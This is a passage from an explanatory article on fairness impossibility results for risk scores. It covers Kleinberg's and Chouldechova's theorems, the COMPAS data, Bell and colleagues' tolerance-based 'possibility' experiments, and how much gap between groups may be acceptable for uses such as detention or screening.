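The balance conditions make $x$ and $y$ the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so do the odds $p/(1-p)$, and the equation can hold for both groups only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates the risks herself.

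### From scores to labels

Courts often use a cut-off to turn a score into a label of high or low risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar limit for labels, using the identity

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

Here $p$ is again the base rate. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool labels high risk. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom it labels low risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high risk who have the outcome.

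For example, take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, and suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in both. In the first group, 500 people have the outcome, and the tool correctly labels 350 of them high risk. For PPV to be 0.7, it must also mislabel 150 of the other 500, so FPR is 0.30. In the second group, it correctly labels 280 of 400 and mislabels 120 of 600, so FPR is 0.20.

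Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Positive predictive value was about the same for both groups at cut-offs of 4 or higher on the ten-point COMPAS scale, so the groups' error rates had to differ. If their false-negative rates had been equal, the false-positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Black defendants had a lower false-negative rate, which made the ratio larger.

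### What happens as the tolerance shrinks

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. The tolerance ε is now a relative error, so each quantity that had to equal another may differ from it by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If a score meets all three conditions to within ε, then either the base rates differ by at most

$$f(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\max\left(1,\ 3\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \tfrac34\right),$$

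or people with the outcome have an average score of at least $1 - f(\varepsilon)$ in both groups. Since $f(\varepsilon)$ shrinks to zero with ε, the situation must approach one of the two exceptions. In this sense the limit is robust.

The bound is weak at tolerances people might use in practice, though. At ε = 1%, $f(\varepsilon)$ is about 0.105, so the theorem does not restrict scores for groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4. At ε = 5%, it allows the base rates to differ by 32 percentage points.

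Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a more informative result, in which the tolerances are ordinary differences. For a calibrated score, let $e = (1-y) + x$ be the total error in the first group. This is 0 for a perfect score and 1 for a score that is the same for everyone in the group. Let $d_1$ be the difference between the groups' average scores for people with the outcome, and $d_0$ the difference for people without it. Then

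$$(p_1 - p_2)\,e = p_2\,d_1 + (1-p_2)\,d_0.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two gaps, so that average equals the difference in base rates times the total error. For a given difference in base rates, the average gap can shrink only if the total error does. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.4 and a total error of 0.7, the gaps average seven points. Reducing both to one point would require a total error of at most 0.1, which few real predictions achieve. Allowing gaps of up to ten points rules out no predictions, because even giving everyone their group's base rate leaves gaps of only ten points.

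### The case for possibility

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that the exact theorem matters less in practice because people who use such tools may accept differences of 2, 5 or even 10 points. They looked for ways to keep PPV and both error rates similar across groups.

They first counted the possible combinations of base rates, PPVs and error rates, rounding each to a whole percentage. Allowing differences of up to ten percentage points instead of none raised the count from 3,640 to 199,314. With a margin of five points, many combinations remained even when the base rates differed by almost 20 points. These counts cover combinations that the identity allows, whether or not anyone has built a model that achieves them.

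Bell and colleagues also give a formula for a version that replaces PPV with overall accuracy. The conditions in that version can all be met exactly, since a tool with false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups is 80% accurate in each, whatever the base rates.

Their main experiment used five datasets, covering Ukrainian exams, Portuguese students, Taiwanese loans, diabetes patients in Bangladesh and an American population survey. They provided 16 outcomes to predict, and pairing these with attributes such as sex, race or education gave 32 cases. In each case, a program searched for a list of people to select in which exactly 30% were selected wrongly. Each group's PPV and both its error rates had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. The program found a suitable list in 29 of the 32 cases, and in 15 of those it found one for every list length.

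Many of these cases were easy because the two groups had similar base rates. The rates differed by less than five points in 15 cases, and by only 0.3 points for boys and girls in Ukrainian mathematics. In the eight cases with a difference of at least ten points, the program succeeded for every length of list in one, for some lengths in five and for none in two. The third case in which it failed for every length had base rates of only 4% and 11%. These rates are less than seven points apart, but the odds differ by a factor of 2.7, and the identity depends on the odds.

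A bigger limitation is that the program was given the true outcomes and could use them to select which errors to make, which is impossible for a model that has to predict the outcomes. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable model is a further problem.

Short lists can also pass without being fair. In the diabetes data, the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, yet the program found lists that selected 5% to 10% of patients. If the PPVs and false-positive rates are equal, the identity implies that men with diabetes must be 11 times as likely to be selected as women with diabetes. Even with the allowed margins, they must be about three times as likely. But a list that includes 2% of women with diabetes and 8% of men with diabetes has false-negative rates of 98% and 92%, which count as nearly equal.

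Later work hasn't settled whether a model without access to the outcomes it predicts can usually keep PPV and both error rates within a modest margin across the two groups. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) supports Bell and colleagues' position, although it credits them with 18 datasets instead of five. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) reports that a method called FairDream made error rates more equal but calibration less equal. Smola and Smola tested several methods on COMPAS and two income datasets, but they compared equal selection rates with equal error rates and did not test calibration.

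### Sharing out the gap

The example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4 shows how both sides can be right. When PPV and FNR were equal, the false-positive rates were 0.30 and 0.20. Suppose we now use a stricter cut-off for the first group and a looser one for the second:

| | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal PPV and FNR | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.20 |
| Two gaps of six points | 0.73 and 0.67 | 0.33 and 0.27 | 0.25 and 0.24 |
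| Three gaps of about four points | 0.72 and 0.68 | 0.32 and 0.28 | 0.26 and 0.23 |
| Three gaps of about one point | 0.95 and 0.94 | 0.055 and 0.045 | 0.05 and 0.04 |

In the second row, one gap of ten points has become two gaps of six. The third row spreads the difference more evenly, so a margin of five points is enough for a tool of ordinary accuracy. In the last row, the margin is one point, so the tool must either be far more accurate or label very few people high risk.

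The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues covers the case where the base rates stay fixed and the tolerance approaches zero. Bell and colleagues instead fix the tolerance and consider base rates that are often close together. A large enough tolerance therefore allows useful tools, even though the groups' base rates still differ.

The cut-offs are one example. Going from the first row to the second removes the high-risk label from about 41 people in the first group, of whom 37% have the outcome. It adds the label to about 36 people in the second group, of whom only a third do. The tool therefore treats some people in the second group more harshly than people in the first who are more likely to have the outcome.

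The low-risk label doesn't mean the same thing for both groups either. In the second and third rows, about 30% of the people labelled low risk in the first group have the outcome, compared with 19% in the second. PPV does not reflect this 11-point gap because it covers only people labelled high risk, but full calibration would rule the gap out. Smola and Smola prove a more general result that if the two groups' data differ at all, then for any finite list of such fairness tests that a model passes, there is another that it fails.

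Another approach applies different conditions to scores and labels. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out when calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. A judge could then rely on the scores, but positive predictive value (PPV) would still differ between the groups.

### When a margin is acceptable

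Whether a gap of six points is acceptable depends mainly on the consequences of the label. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the difference between two groups' average penalties is that penalty times the gap in how often they receive the label. If the label adds a year in detention, then in the first row of the table, people in the first group who would not reoffend spend an average of 36 days longer in detention than their counterparts in the second group. In the second row, this difference falls to three days. But among people who would reoffend, those in the first group spend an average of 22 days less in detention in the second row, while in the first row there is no difference.

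*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the most important fairness measure depends on how the score is used. For a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false-negative rates may matter most. For detention, equal false-positive rates matter most, because a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one cut-off to all her patients needs calibrated scores. It makes sense to allow the smallest gap between groups on the most harmful error and larger gaps on other measures.

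How large a gap looks also depends on whether we measure it as a difference or a ratio. Bell and colleagues used ratios in their experiment because false-positive rates of 0.2% and 4% are within five percentage points of each other, though one is 20 times the other. The four-fifths rule in American employment law also uses a ratio, treating a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as evidence of discrimination. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes this rule as a general convention in fairness research. In the first row of the table, the tool labels 50% of one group and 40% of the other high risk. If the label were a job offer, these rates would just meet the rule, even though one group's false-positive rate is only two thirds of the other's. Bell and colleagues recommend choosing the acceptable margin in advance, in consultation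 with experts and the people affected.

All these calculations also assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate. COMPAS data record arrests, and if police catch a larger share of the offenders in one group, a tool can stay within every margin for arrests but exceed one for actual offences. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a similar problem in hiring. After researchers resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates, the groups appeared to be treated equally on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.
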